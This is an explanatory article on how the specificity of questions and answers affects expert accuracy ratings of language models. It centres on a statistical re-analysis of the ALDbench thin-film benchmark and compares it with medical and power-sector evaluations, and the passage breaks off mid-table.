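# Generic and specific answers from language models: how specificity affects the accuracy ratings experts give

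## What makes an answer generic, specific or hedged

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer one question at several levels of detail. Asked when Albert Einstein was born, a model might reply "14 March 1879", "1879", "in the nineteenth century" or "probably 14 March 1879". All four answers are correct, but they aren't equally useful, and a model with only partial information about the date would run a different risk of error with each. Anyone who scores such answers for accuracy has to decide how much credit to give for detail. In medicine and materials science, the scorer is often an expert who reads free-form answers and has considerable room for judgement.

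### Detail and doubt

The first three replies differ in granularity, the level of detail of a claim. *Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026), a paper on measuring granularity automatically, gives the example of a sentence about the skateboarder Tony Hawk. A writer can describe the same fact in less detail by saying he was born in California or the United States instead of San Diego, or by calling him "a skateboarder" or "a sportsman" instead of using his name.

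An answer is specific when it gives details that rule out many alternatives, as "14 March 1879" does. An answer is generic when it is broad enough to be true even if the details vary, as with "in the nineteenth century". Both terms are relative, since "1879" is specific compared with the century and generic compared with the full date.

How far a claim narrows down the possibilities is its informativeness, and for dates there is a neat way to put a number on it. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, who also use Einstein's birthday as their illustration, start from a window of 1,000 years and treat every day in it as equally likely. They then compute

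informativeness = log(1,000 years ÷ time the answer leaves open) ÷ log(1,000 years ÷ one day).

A thousand years hold about 365,000 days. The full date leaves one possible day and scores 1. The year leaves 365 and scores about 0.54, while the century leaves 36,500 and scores about 0.18. Because the score is logarithmic, each tenfold cut in the number of possible days earns the same credit. The choice of window matters a lot, since someone who already knows that Einstein was publishing physics papers in 1905 learns next to nothing from "in the nineteenth century".

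The most generic answers are true but useless. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) calls an answer trivial if someone could give it with the name in the question blanked out, such as "Earth" for where a given actress was born. "In the past" would be a trivial answer to a question about a date in Einstein's life.

A hedged answer, such as "Probably 14 March 1879", expresses doubt about a claim without changing the claim itself. *Hedged Assertion*, by the philosophers Benton and van Elswyk (2020), distinguishes an assertion's content, which is the proposition put forward, from its force, which is the way the speaker takes responsibility for that proposition. "Jane left the party" and "Jane left the party, I think" have the same content, but the speaker of the second sentence takes less responsibility for it.

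Suppose Einstein had really been born on 10 March 1879. The generic answer "1879" would still be true, but the hedged answer "probably 14 March 1879" would give the wrong date. As Ellinger and Groh point out, "probably" in front of a full date also doesn't show whether the doubt concerns the day, the month or the year. A speaker who answers only "1879" at least shows which part of the date they would stand behind.

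The line between hedging an answer and changing its content is not always clear. "Probably" can be part of the content. If a historian asks which of two recorded dates is more likely, a reply containing "probably" is a claim about likelihood, and Benton and van Elswyk would not count it as a hedge. They also note that some writers use "hedge" for words that make the content vaguer. "Around 1879" is an example. It includes 1878 and 1880, so it is a more generic claim than "1879", however cautious it may sound.

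An answer can also become more specific by including more information. "He was born on 14 March 1879 in Ulm" adds a place but leaves the date as precise as before. Ellinger and colleagues distinguish added information from finer granularity. A grader has reason to do the same, because an added statement is another thing to check, while a more precise date makes an existing statement easier to get wrong.

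Length is a poor guide to whether an answer is generic, specific or hedged. A discursive answer is long but surveys options or background without committing to an answer, whereas a generic answer does answer the question, though broadly. For example, a discursive reply to a question about Einstein's birth date might describe Ulm, the family's move to Munich, the papers of 1905 and the way biographers use civil registers, but never give the date. Every sentence may be true, and several may be detailed. The term comes from *Benchmarking large language models for materials synthesis* (Yanguas-Gil, Dearing and colleagues, 2024), which contrasts specific responses with "generic or discursive answers" to questions about atomic layer deposition, a technique for growing thin films.

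People vary how specific their answers are without much thought. Yona and colleagues imagine a parent being asked for different people's dates of birth. The parent gives the full date for a son, may give only a year or a decade for a celebrity, and abstains (declines to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know") when asked about a stranger. A generic answer can be an honest report of partial knowledge, as it is here, or a way of avoiding the question.

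### A narrow question can get a broad reply

A question's specificity is how narrow and quantitative an answer it calls for. "When was Einstein born?" could be answered with a year or a full date, so "On what date was Einstein born?" is more specific. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, wanted each question in SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions, to have exactly one right answer. They therefore had question writers ask "what year" or "what date" instead of "when". Writers also could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right, so they had to ask which city or which company.

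A carefully worded question specifies what the asker wants, but it doesn't guarantee an answer that matches. Someone could answer "On what date was Einstein born?" with "1879" or with the paragraph about Ulm and Munich. *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), an entry in a shared task on detecting unclear replies by public officials in political interviews, has a label "General" for a reply that "lacks the requested specificity". It has separate labels for half-answers, ignoring the question, declining to answer and claiming not to know.

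How to grade a partial or hedged answer is a matter of convention. Under the rules of Wei and colleagues, if the reference answer is the full date, "1879" counts as "not attempted" because it omits part of the reference without contradicting it. "Probably 10 March 1879" counts as incorrect because it contradicts the reference, even though it is hedged. Another evaluator could reasonably grade "1879" as correct or half correct.

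The specificity of the question and the specificity of the answer need separate measurements. Ellinger and colleagues score the granularity of the question, the reference answer and the model's answer individually. Difficulty is a different property from specificity. A question can be narrow and easy, such as when Einstein was born, or broad and still debated, such as why he never fully accepted quantum mechanics.

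### How experts grade an answer

In expert evaluations, the experts sometimes write the questions themselves. In other cases researchers collect questions people already ask, as Shi, Tang and colleagues (2026) did in *Comprehensive evaluation of large language models for pediatric pectus excavatum education*. Pectus excavatum is a sunken breastbone. The team gathered 50 candidate questions from clinical guidelines, hospital web pages and patient communities, then cut them to 30 by dropping duplicates, questions that depended on an individual child's test results, and questions too specialised for general patient education. These exclusions are sensible for a study of patient education, but they remove many of the narrowest questions, and without narrow questions researchers can learn little about how well models answer them.

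Shi and colleagues asked five models each question in a new conversation and limited replies to 300 Chinese characters, which left little room for digression. Six surgeons who treat the condition then rated every reply without knowing which model had produced it. They had for reference a list of key points that the researchers had drawn from clinical guidelines.

The surgeons gave their ratings on a Likert scale, a short set of ordered, numbered options. These scales often have five points, with 1 the worst and 5 the best, but Shi's team used six. Their rubric, the written criteria for assigning scores, defines an accuracy score of 1 as "Completely inaccurate, with serious errors", 4 as "Generally accurate, with only a few errors" and 6 as having no evident errors. Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, recommend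 defining scores this way so that every grader knows what each number means.

The surgeons' rubric combines the number of errors with their seriousness, so an accuracy rating of this sort is not the share of an answer's claims that are true. A reply with "important errors" gets a 3, while one with "minor flaws" gets a 5. If a model gives Einstein's birthday as 10 March 1879, one grader could see a minor flaw in a mostly correct date and another could see a wrong answer to a question about a date, so their ratings could differ by several points. The same error in a long and otherwise correct biography might barely lower the rating.

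Accuracy is usually one of several criteria. Shi and colleagues define completeness as the extent to which a reply covers everything essential to the query, and relevance as the extent to which it addresses the query directly and leaves out unrelated material. Specificity is less often a separate criterion, but Yanguas-Gil and colleagues include it, on a scale from "Too broad" to "Targeted". In principle, an answer can meet some of these criteria and fail others. "In the nineteenth century" is accurate and relevant but not specific, and the paragraph about Ulm and Munich is accurate but neither complete nor relevant.

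Some definitions of accuracy blur the line between a vague answer and a wrong one. Tam and colleagues define an accurate response as "factually correct, precise, and free of errors", and Shi's team also includes "precise" in its definition. A grader who takes that word to mean "exact" could reasonably mark down "in the nineteenth century" on accuracy, although nothing in it is false. Both teams also include sufficient detail in their definitions of completeness, so an answer could lose points twice for one vague phrase. *ChatGPT in Occupational Medicine*, a comparison of chatbot and human answers, also includes "precise" in its definition of accuracy, but lists precision as a separate criterion, meaning that an answer is concise and to the point.

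In *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025) show that evaluations of language systems may use "fluency" to mean grammar in one study and grammar plus logic in another. They suggest asking what makes one system better than another in a given evaluation. For accuracy ratings, the question is whether a better system only has to make fewer false statements or must also give enough detail.

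### Three meanings of a trade-off

"Specificity trades off against accuracy" sounds like a single claim. People use it for at least three, and each needs its own evidence.

To test whether specific questions get lower accuracy ratings, researchers need many questions that range from broad to narrow, a specificity score for each, and expert ratings of the answers. They also have to compare questions of similar difficulty, because narrow questions may get lower ratings simply for being harder. The atomic layer deposition benchmark, among others, provides data like these. But researchers can't tell from the questions' specificity scores and the accuracy ratings alone how specific the answers were, or how many of their statements were false.

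Another claim is that specific answers are more often false. Testing this requires checking answers against a source, not just collecting ratings. The cleanest comparison stays within one question and checks whether the model gets the century right, then the year, then the day. Part of the result is certain in advance, because a full date can't be right if its year is wrong. Comparing across questions is riskier, because a model might give detail only where it has the knowledge. If it gives exact dates for Einstein and only centuries for obscure medieval monks, its specific answers could well be more reliable.

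The phrase can also mean that graders treat vagueness itself as good or bad, whether or not the answer is true. Only an experiment that holds the truth fixed and varies the detail can really show this. For example, some experts could rate "1879" and others "14 March 1879", both correct, to see whether the accuracy ratings differ. The experiment would then repeat the comparison with a wrong year and a wrong full date. Even without an experiment, researchers can ask graders to judge truth and detail separately. Ellinger and Groh had annotators compare the granularity of paired answers regardless of whether the answers were correct. A pure accuracy rating would need the opposite instruction, to judge the truth and ignore the detail.

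A low average score on narrow questions can have very different explanations. The models may be giving exact numbers that are wrong, or they may be answering, correctly, that it depends on the conditions, and experts who wanted a number are rating that answer inaccurate. A developer would train the model to give less detail if they believed the first explanation and more if they believed the second.

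## The study in which experts rated answers to specific questions less accurate

This problem of interpretation comes up in ALDbench, a set of 70 open questions about atomic layer deposition (ALD). Yanguas-Gil and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory published it in December 2024, with a journal version in 2025. They found that experts rated a model's answers less accurate when the questions were more specific. The difference was fairly large, but it is based on few ratings.

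ALD grows a thin film by exposing a surface to two gases in turn, a precursor and a co-reactant, and flushing the chamber in between. Each gas reacts only until it has used up the available surface sites, so every cycle adds a small, repeatable thickness called the growth per cycle. Researchers usually give this in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre. The team chose the field partly because many ALD processes have a well-defined growth per cycle, which allows questions with numerical answers.

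### Seventy questions and seven graders

Six of the paper's eight co-authors wrote the questions to resemble what a researcher new to a process might ask an AI assistant. The team then sorted them into four groups: 22 on how to grow a particular material, 16 on details of particular processes, 27 on general knowledge and 5 on applications. Some are broad, such as "What materials can be synthesized via ALD?" Others are very narrow, such as one about the growth per cycle of magnesium oxide from a named precursor and water at 200 °C.

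The study used OpenAI's GPT-4o without search or standing instructions. The team sent each question separately so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. They set the randomness of the output low and graded one answer per question.

The ALDbench team also tried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only GPT-4o gave answers good enough to merit a full study. GPT-4o is now several generations old, and nobody appears to have published a re-run with a newer model. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) reviews the work on ALD and mentions no re-run. It does include newer models in a different test, in which an AI agent had to pick the right gases for a requested film. GPT-4o scored 0.72 out of 1, while OpenAI's later o3 and GPT-5 scored 0.96 and 0.93. Newer models would probably invent fewer chemical processes on ALDbench too. But the agent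 had to name particular gases, so these scores don't show how often newer models would give a broad range when allowed to.

Seven of the eight co-authors graded the answers, so at least five of the graders also wrote questions. The graders scored each question from 1 to 5 for difficulty ("Easy, early graduate" to "Hard, top expert") and specificity ("General" to "Specific, quantitative"). They also scored the answers from 1 to 5 for overall quality, specificity, relevance ("Irrelevant fluff" to "Relevant answer") and accuracy ("All made up" to "All correct").

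The rubric describes only the two ends of each scale, so experts have to decide for themselves what accuracy score a true but uselessly broad answer deserves. Taken literally, "All correct" means a 5, but an expert who wanted a specific figure might give the answer a 3.

All seven experts scored all 70 questions, but they could choose which answers to review. They produced 236 reviews out of a possible 490, or about 3.4 per answer. The paper doesn't describe how they chose. If they mostly reviewed answers to narrow questions within their own specialism and to broad questions from any area, they may have been better at spotting faults in the answers to the narrow ones.

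### High ratings overall, lower ones for specific questions

GPT-4o's average scores were above the middle of the scale on all four criteria, and highest on accuracy. The team averaged each expert's scores before averaging across experts, so that someone who reviewed many answers didn't count for more. They also used a correlation coefficient to measure how closely each criterion tracked overall quality from question to question. A coefficient of 1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means none.

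| Criterion for the answer | Mean score | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 3.7 | – |
| Specificity | 3.6 | 0.75 |
| Relevance | 3.7 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy | 3.9 | 0.83 |

Low scores were more common for specificity than for accuracy. At least one expert gave the answer a 1 or 2 for specificity on 29 of the 70 questions, and for accuracy on 18.

Yanguas-Gil and colleagues split all the scores into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3) to find out which kinds of questions led to low scores. For example, they counted the high and low accuracy ratings for answers to highly specific questions and for answers to all other questions. They made eight such comparisons, pairing each of two properties of the question with each of four properties of the answer. For each pair, they ran Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability (the p-value) of an association at least as strong as the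 one observed if the two properties were unrelated.

| Criterion for the answer | p-value, question difficulty | p-value, question specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.033 | 0.339 |
| Specificity | 0.778 | 0.280 |
| Relevance | 0.016 | 0.342 |
| Accuracy | 0.350 | 0.007 |

Three of the p-values fall below the usual threshold of 0.05. Answers to harder questions got lower ratings for quality and relevance, and answers to more specific questions got lower ratings for accuracy.

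The difficulty of the questions doesn't seem to explain the accuracy result. The experts' difficulty and specificity scores had a correlation of only 0.12, and difficulty had no clear relationship with accuracy. However, the experts judged how hard the questions are for people. A question may be hard for a language model because few papers cover the process, even if a specialist would call it easy.

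The size of the effect has to be calculated from the paper's appendix, which gives the four counts used for each p-value. For question specificity and accuracy, the counts are 33, 34, 115 and 53, but the table's labels are probably reversed.

According to the printed labels, only 67 of the 235 accuracy ratings in the table were high (the table is missing one of the 236 reviews). Even if all 67 were 5s and all the others were 3s, the average would be 3.57, well below the 3.9 that the team reports. The reported average weights each expert equally, so it could differ somewhat from the average of all ratings, but it's hard to see how the gap could be this large. If the row labels are swapped, 168 of the ratings were high, which is consistent with an average of 3.9.

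The column labels have a similar problem. According to the printed labels, 63% of the ratings belong to questions with a specificity score of 4 or 5, although the average score was 3.0 and the team describes the scores as clustering around the middle. The difficulty tables are even harder to reconcile. If their labels are right, the questions behind the reviews had an average difficulty of at least 3.07, while the average over all 70 questions was 2.7.

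It matters that both sets of labels are wrong. Swapping only the rows would reverse the finding, and specific questions would have received higher accuracy ratings. Swapping both agrees with the reported averages and with the team's own description of the result, and gives this table:

| Specificity of the question | Accuracy 4 or 5 | Accuracy 1 to 3 | Share rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | 53 | 34 | 61% |
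| 1 to 3 | 115 | 33 | 78% |

On the more specific questions, the odds of a high accuracy rating were 53 to 34, or about 1.6. On the rest they were 115 to 33, or about 3.5. Dividing one by the other gives an odds ratio of about 0.45, which is the same with the printed labels. (Another cell in the appendix, in the table for quality and difficulty, is 132 but should almost certainly be 102, because only then do the counts add up to 235.)

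With the corrected labels, high ratings were also less common on specific questions for quality (54% against 61%), relevance (53% against 59%) and answer specificity (45% against 53%). These gaps are small enough to be due to chance. But the difference runs in the same direction on all four criteria, including accuracy, so the drop in accuracy ratings may be the clearest case of a general drop.

### How firm the result is

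If no property of the questions were related to the ratings, eight independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about a third of the time. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 ÷ 8 = 0.00625. The accuracy result has a p-value of 0.007, slightly above the corrected threshold.

Missing the corrected threshold by so little doesn't mean much. An ordinary chi-squared test on the same four counts gives a p-value of about 0.0059, just below that threshold. The Bonferroni correction is also stricter than necessary when tests are correlated, as these are, because ratings for quality, relevance and accuracy tend to rise and fall together.

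A more serious problem is that Fisher's test treats the 235 ratings as independent, although they come from only 70 answers. If GPT-4o gave a bad answer to one specific question and four experts marked it down, the test counts four failures instead of one.

If ratings of the same answer have a correlation of 0.3 and the experts agree on how specific each question is, 235 ratings carry about as much information as 138 independent ones. By a rough calculation, the p-value then rises to around 0.035, which is still below 0.05 but well above the corrected threshold. The true correlation could be lower or higher.

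The ratings also come from only seven experts, each with their own habits. If one expert tends to call questions specific and rates strictly, while another tends to call them general and rates generously, specific questions will appear to get lower accuracy ratings in the pooled data, even if neither expert rates the two kinds of question differently. An expert who rates everything highly would also help to hide a real effect.

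The same expert scored both the question's specificity and the answer's accuracy, so a disappointing answer could have affected both scores. An expert who had just read an answer without the number they were hoping for may have rated it less accurate and also decided that the question was very specific. Most of the graders had also written questions, so they may have had a particular answer in mind and marked down anything less exact.

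Some of these problems have a standard remedy, an ordinal mixed model (also called a cumulative link mixed model). For accuracy ratings it could look like this, where *k* is 1, 2, 3 or 4:

log odds of a rating above *k* = *b* × question specificity + question effect + grader effect − threshold *k*

The main number is *b*, which would be negative if more specific questions got lower ratings. The question effect accounts for answers that are worse for reasons unrelated to specificity, so four low ratings of one answer no longer count as four separate failures. The grader effect accounts for some graders being stricter than others. In *Rating norms should be calculated from cumulative link mixed effects models*, Taylor, Rousselet and colleagues (2022) argue for using models of this kind to summarise how people rate things such as words or photographs.

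The thresholds let the steps on the scale differ in size. This is useful because people may hesitate to give the lowest score, as the linguistic study *Adaptation at the Syntax–Semantics Interface* points out, and that would make the step from 2 down to 1 bigger than the step from 3 to 2. The model also uses all five scores, whereas the team's split into high and low treats an accuracy score of 3, a middling mark, the same as a 1, which means "All made up".

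A gap like the one in ALDbench can remain after accounting for differences between raters and between items. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), people rated labels for concepts from 1 to 5. They gave a 4 or 5 to 79% of the labels from an automated system and 63% of those written by people, close to ALDbench's 78% and 61%. A mixed model with effects for raters and items gave an odds ratio of 2.38, with a 95% credible interval from 1.23 to 4.01. The interval is wide but excludes 1, which would mean no difference.

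For ALDbench, it would also make sense to replace each grader's own specificity score for a question with the average from the other six experts, so that a grader's disappointment with an answer could not influence both the specificity score and the accuracy rating. Including answer length, as *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) did for diabetes advice, would also help in case experts dislike long answers. No statistical model can make up for the graders having written the questions, though, so fixing that would require outside experts.

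The result is promising but tentative. The drop from 78% to 61% is big enough to matter to anyone using such a model, but the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio would run from about 0.25 to 0.80 even if all the ratings were independent, and clustering probably makes it wider.

### False details or broad ranges

Even if a better analysis confirms the result, the low ratings could reflect either false details or true answers that were too broad. Yanguas-Gil and colleagues found both faults when they examined some of the answers in detail.

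The team identified at least five suspected hallucinations, plausible statements that the model had made up. When asked for a good way to grow magnesium fluoride (MgF2), GPT-4o suggested four sources of fluorine. Two were real options, but the team found no ALD process for MgF2 that used the other two, the gases NF3 and SF6. The model also proposed cobalt nitrate as a precursor for cobalt oxide (Co3O4), but the team found no process in the literature that used it for this purpose.

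These examples show that GPT-4o could invent details, but not that it did so more often when questions were specific. Both come from the "how to grow" group, where the questions are as open as "How do I grow Co3O4 via ALD?" The team looked there because proposed processes are easy to check against the literature. Supporting the false-detail explanation would require separate counts of false statements for broad and narrow questions, which the team didn't report.

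In *Plasma ALD of Fluorides* (2017), Knoops, Vos and colleagues used SF6 plasma to grow aluminium fluoride and suggested that the approach could work for other metal fluorides. The ALDbench team knew of research along these lines and thought that, in the MgF2 example, the model had misapplied a real association. In September 2025, researchers in Xiamen and Fuzhou reported in *Temperature-Dependent Growth Mechanisms and Optical Properties of MgF2 Thin Films* that they had grown MgF2 from a magnesium precursor and SF6 plasma. They said this use of SF6 plasma had not been reported before.

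GPT-4o had written that gases like SF6 "can be used", which was wrong as a summary of published work but turned out to be at least partly right about the chemistry. The part of the answer that the team quotes doesn't mention a plasma. An expert who checks an answer against the literature can establish that nobody has reported a process, which isn't quite the same as showing that it doesn't work.

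GPT-4o's other fault was vagueness. It gave ranges where the team wanted precise values, for example for the growth per cycle of zinc oxide and for process temperatures. The team calls these answers factually correct but says that they "fall short of the expected level of precision", and describes this pattern as consistent with the lower accuracy ratings on specific questions. If that's the explanation, some experts gave lower accuracy ratings for a lack of detail, even though the rubric has a separate scale for detail.

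But none of the 70 questions asks for the growth per cycle of zinc oxide. The range probably appeared in an answer to a broader question, such as "How do I grow ZnO by ALD?", so it doesn't show how GPT-4o responded when someone asked directly for a number.

A range can also be the best answer available. Erwin Kessels, a physicist at Eindhoven University of Technology, notes in AtomicLimits' *ALD/ALE 2026 in Tampa* (2026) that growth per cycle can depend on the reactor, surface preparation, temperature calibration and the method used to measure the film. When Knoops and colleagues grew aluminium fluoride, the growth per cycle fell from 1.5 Å at 50 °C to 0.5 Å at 300 °C. For MgF2, the Xiamen and Fuzhou team measured about 2 Å with SF6 plasma, compared with about 0.4 Å in earlier work that used a different fluorine source at a similar temperature.

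ALDbench includes the question "What is the typical growth per cycle (GPC) of MoS2 ALD?", which doesn't specify a precursor or a temperature, so a range would be a sensible answer. The magnesium oxide question specifies the precursor, the co-reactant and the temperature, so an expert has much better reason to expect a single figure. Both questions are quantitative and could get a high specificity score, but a range is a failing only in an answer to the magnesium oxide question.

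GPT-4o tended to list precursors and co-reactants as if any of them could be combined with any other. Each item on such a list may be correct even though some of the combinations don't work. One expert could judge the list to be true but lacking in detail, while another could judge it to be a false claim about which gases react with each other.

The published counts can't distinguish between the two explanations. The 34 low accuracy ratings on specific questions could all have gone to answers with invented details, or all to answers with true but broad ranges, and the table and p-value would be the same. A mixed model wouldn't help, because it would also use only the ratings.

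The finding depends on a difference of about 15 ratings. Of the 87 ratings on specific questions, 34 were low, and about 19 would have been low if experts had been as generous as they were on the other questions. Three or four experts reviewed a typical answer, so a handful of bad answers could account for the whole difference.

The specificity ratings don't settle whether GPT-4o responded to specific questions with broad ranges. If it did, experts should have rated those answers less specific. They did so slightly, with 45% high ratings against 53% for the other answers, but with a p-value of 0.280 this difference could easily be chance. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.43 to 1.24, so the gap could be as large as the one for accuracy or could go the other way.

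Another problem is that the scale, which runs from "Too broad" to "Targeted", measures whether an answer suits the question rather than how much detail it contains. For example, "between 0.5 and 1.5 Å" could be well targeted in an answer about ALD in general but too broad in an answer about one process at one temperature.

None of this shows a trade-off between specific and accurate answers. The test that gave 0.007 compared accuracy with the specificity of the *questions*. The team didn't publish a direct comparison of accuracy with the specificity of the *answers*, but their other results put a limit on it. Across the 70 questions, answer specificity had a correlation of 0.75 with quality, and accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with quality. When two things both track a third this closely, they can't be unrelated to each other. The lowest possible correlation between them is

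0.75 × 0.83 − √((1 − 0.75²) × (1 − 0.83²)) ≈ 0.25.

Answers that experts considered more specific also tended to get higher accuracy ratings. This doesn't prove that adding detail makes an answer more accurate. GPT-4o may have given more detail and made fewer errors on some topics than on others, or an expert's general impression of an answer may have raised or lowered both ratings together.

Later summaries are less precise than the original paper, whose abstract describes the accuracy of the answers "as graded by the human experts". In the 2026 review, Yanguas-Gil writes that "more specific questions led to less accurate answers", which omits the graders and presents a correlation as a cause. The American Institute of Physics news item *Evaluating generative AI for research using an open-ended benchmark* (2025) describes the model as struggling with "the more difficult and specific questions".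 This combines two separate results, since difficulty was associated with lower quality and relevance ratings, and specificity with lower accuracy ratings.

Yanguas-Gil, Dearing and colleagues publicly released GPT-4o's answers and the experts' evaluations in *aldbench* in April 2025. Other ALD researchers could read the answers behind the 34 low ratings without seeing the scores, and mark whether each one contains a false statement, is too broad, or both. They would need to do the same for a sample of the highly rated answers, to see whether those have similar faults.

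## Whether the pattern holds in medicine, engineering and estimation

ALDbench covers only one technique for growing thin films, so its result would matter much more if experts in other fields found the same pattern. Many researchers have compared how well models answer different kinds of question, but few set out to compare specific questions with general ones. In one of the most widely reported comparisons, narrower questions got better ratings.

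### Health questions with short answers

Nicholas Tiller and colleagues published that comparison, an audit of health chatbots, in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. In February 2025 they had asked each of five chatbots 50 questions, with ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*, lists the versions as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Grok 2 and ChatGPT 3.5, all far behind today's models. Two experts in each field rated every answer as non-problematic, somewhat problematic or highly problematic, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. An answer was problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay reader to an ineffective treatment or to harm.

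Each chatbot got 25 closed questions, as Daily Sabah's *Popular AI chatbots often give problematic health advice* reports, and so 25 open-ended ones. Closed questions had a pre-defined answer, often only one, while open-ended questions usually called for a list. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* gives two of the counts for open-ended questions, and the rest follow from the overall percentages:

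| Rating | Open-ended questions | Closed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Non-problematic | 51 (41%) | 75 (60%) |
| Somewhat problematic | 34 (27%) | 41 (33%) |
| Highly problematic | 40 (32%) | 9 (7%) |

This would be the reverse of the ALDbench result only if "closed" meant "specific". A closed question such as "Does 5G cause cancer?" is narrow, but it can be answered "no" without any detail. Answering the open-ended question "Which supplements are best for overall health?" takes several names and perhaps some doses, so the chatbots may well have given more details in their answers to the open-ended questions.

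Lists also give a model more chances to make a mistake. Suppose each item on a list is as likely to be highly problematic as a whole closed answer (7.2%), and the items are independent. A list of five then has a 1 − 0.928⁵ ≈ 31% chance of containing at least one such item, close to the 32% in the table. The match is partly luck, because real lists vary in length and the experts judged each answer as a whole. Still, the number of items alone could produce a gap of this size.

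Some questions also contain a dubious assumption. One example in The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope* is a question about how much raw milk to drink for its health benefits. It is a quantitative question, but any amount would be a bad answer. A chatbot can at least answer no to "Is the carnivore diet healthy?" Tiller's team wrote the questions to push chatbots towards misinformation, so assumptions like this probably harmed the answers more than they would in everyday use.

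The ratings measure more than accuracy. According to BMJ Group, the team also considered completeness and whether a chatbot gave scientific and unscientific claims equal weight. An answer with no false statements could therefore lose marks for treating both kinds of claim equally.

### Five properties that change together

Tiller's team varied the format of the questions, and several other things changed with it. The same is true of most comparisons between kinds of question. Five properties are especially easy to confuse:

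- how specific the question is
- how difficult it is for someone who knows the field
- how open the format is, from a choice between given options to a free-form reply
- how rare the fact is in the text a model learned from
- how easily a grader can check the answer

*Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model* (Dennstädt, Schmerder and colleagues, 2025) gives the maximum dose of paracetamol for a patient with side effects as an example of a question a doctor might ask an AI. The question is very specific, but it is also easy, and a grader can check the answer in seconds because it appears in many leaflets. ALDbench's question about the growth per cycle of magnesium oxide from a named precursor is about as specific, but far fewer texts contain the answer. If a model gets the dose right and the growth per cycle wrong, specificity is unlikely to be the reason.

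### Taking away the options

The clearest evidence on format comes from EPRI, the Electric Power Research Institute. Its benchmark has more than 2,100 questions and answers from 94 power-sector experts, according to Electrical India's *EPRI Publishes First Electric Sector Benchmarking Results of Public LLMs*. The institute first asked multiple-choice questions, then repeated them with web search. Finally, as EPRI (2026) describes, it reworded a subset as open-ended questions. These are the scores, in per cent, from the slides of EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025):

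| Model | Multiple choice | Multiple choice with search | Open-ended with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 88 | 88 | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 87 | 88 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 | 88 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84 | 88 | 63 |

Scores fall by an average of about 27 points from the second column to the third. Rewording a question in this way changes its format but not its subject, so a move from general to specific questions can't explain the drop. Lucky guesses explain little of it. If every question had four options, a model that knew 84% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 88%, a gain of only 4 points. A bigger worry is that EPRI reworded only some of the questions, and these may have been harder than average.

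Grading may have contributed to the drop, along with the difficulty of answering without options. According to EPRI Journal, software scored the answers, and expert review was optional. Software can easily check which option a model picked, but it is more likely to misjudge a correct answer that is worded unexpectedly.

Medical questions show a similar drop. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* that Singh and colleagues removed the answer options and found that the performance of medical models fell by 39%. ALDbench can't show this effect because all 70 of its questions are open-ended.

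A team at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, found a much bigger gap in accuracy between naming a single diagnosis and listing possible ones. They tested 21 models on 29 clinical cases, and medical students scored the answers against a standard medical manual, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. Given all the patient's details, every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time, Mass General Brigham reports. But all the models failed more than 80% of the time when they had to list the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

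The scoring exaggerates this contrast. 2 Minute Medicine defines the failure rate as the share of questions "not answered fully correctly", so a list with one important omission counts as a failure. The models also had less information when they made the list than when they gave the final diagnosis. The researchers, however, blame the models' tendency to "collapse prematurely into single answers" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If they're right, the problem here was too much commitment to one answer, whereas the ALDbench team complained of too little commitment.

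### Harder questions

Philipp's team kept the question format fixed and measured how accuracy varied with difficulty. Five models, most of them small, filled in the blank on 3,800 German medical flashcards. At least two physicians marked each answer correct or incorrect and rated each question easy, medium or hard. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, correctly answered 75.9% of the questions in the easiest group and 47.3% in the hardest.

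A blank on a flashcard nearly always calls for a particular term or value, so specificity probably varied much less than difficulty. Rarity is harder to rule out, because physicians and models may both find a question hard when the fact seldom comes up. The physicians also saw the models' answers while rating the question, and seeing many wrong answers could make any question look hard. ALDbench has the same weakness. The physicians barely agreed about difficulty, scoring 0.208 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

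Stronger models lose much less accuracy on hard questions. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* covers 793 questions from the Japanese national medical examination. GPT-5 answered 97.5% of the easy questions and 92.5% of the difficult ones correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 dropped more, from 98.2% on the easy questions to 87.2% on the difficult ones.

Dennstädt and colleagues had human answers to compare with the model's. They collected questions that had come up in the daily work of radiation oncologists and picked 50 at random. Three senior specialists answered them, and so did Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. Physicians then rated the quality of each answer from 1 to 5 without being told who or what had written it. The specialists' own difficulty ratings divide the questions into three groups:

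| Difficulty | Questions | Model's mean score | Specialists' mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 15 | 4.00 | 3.73 |
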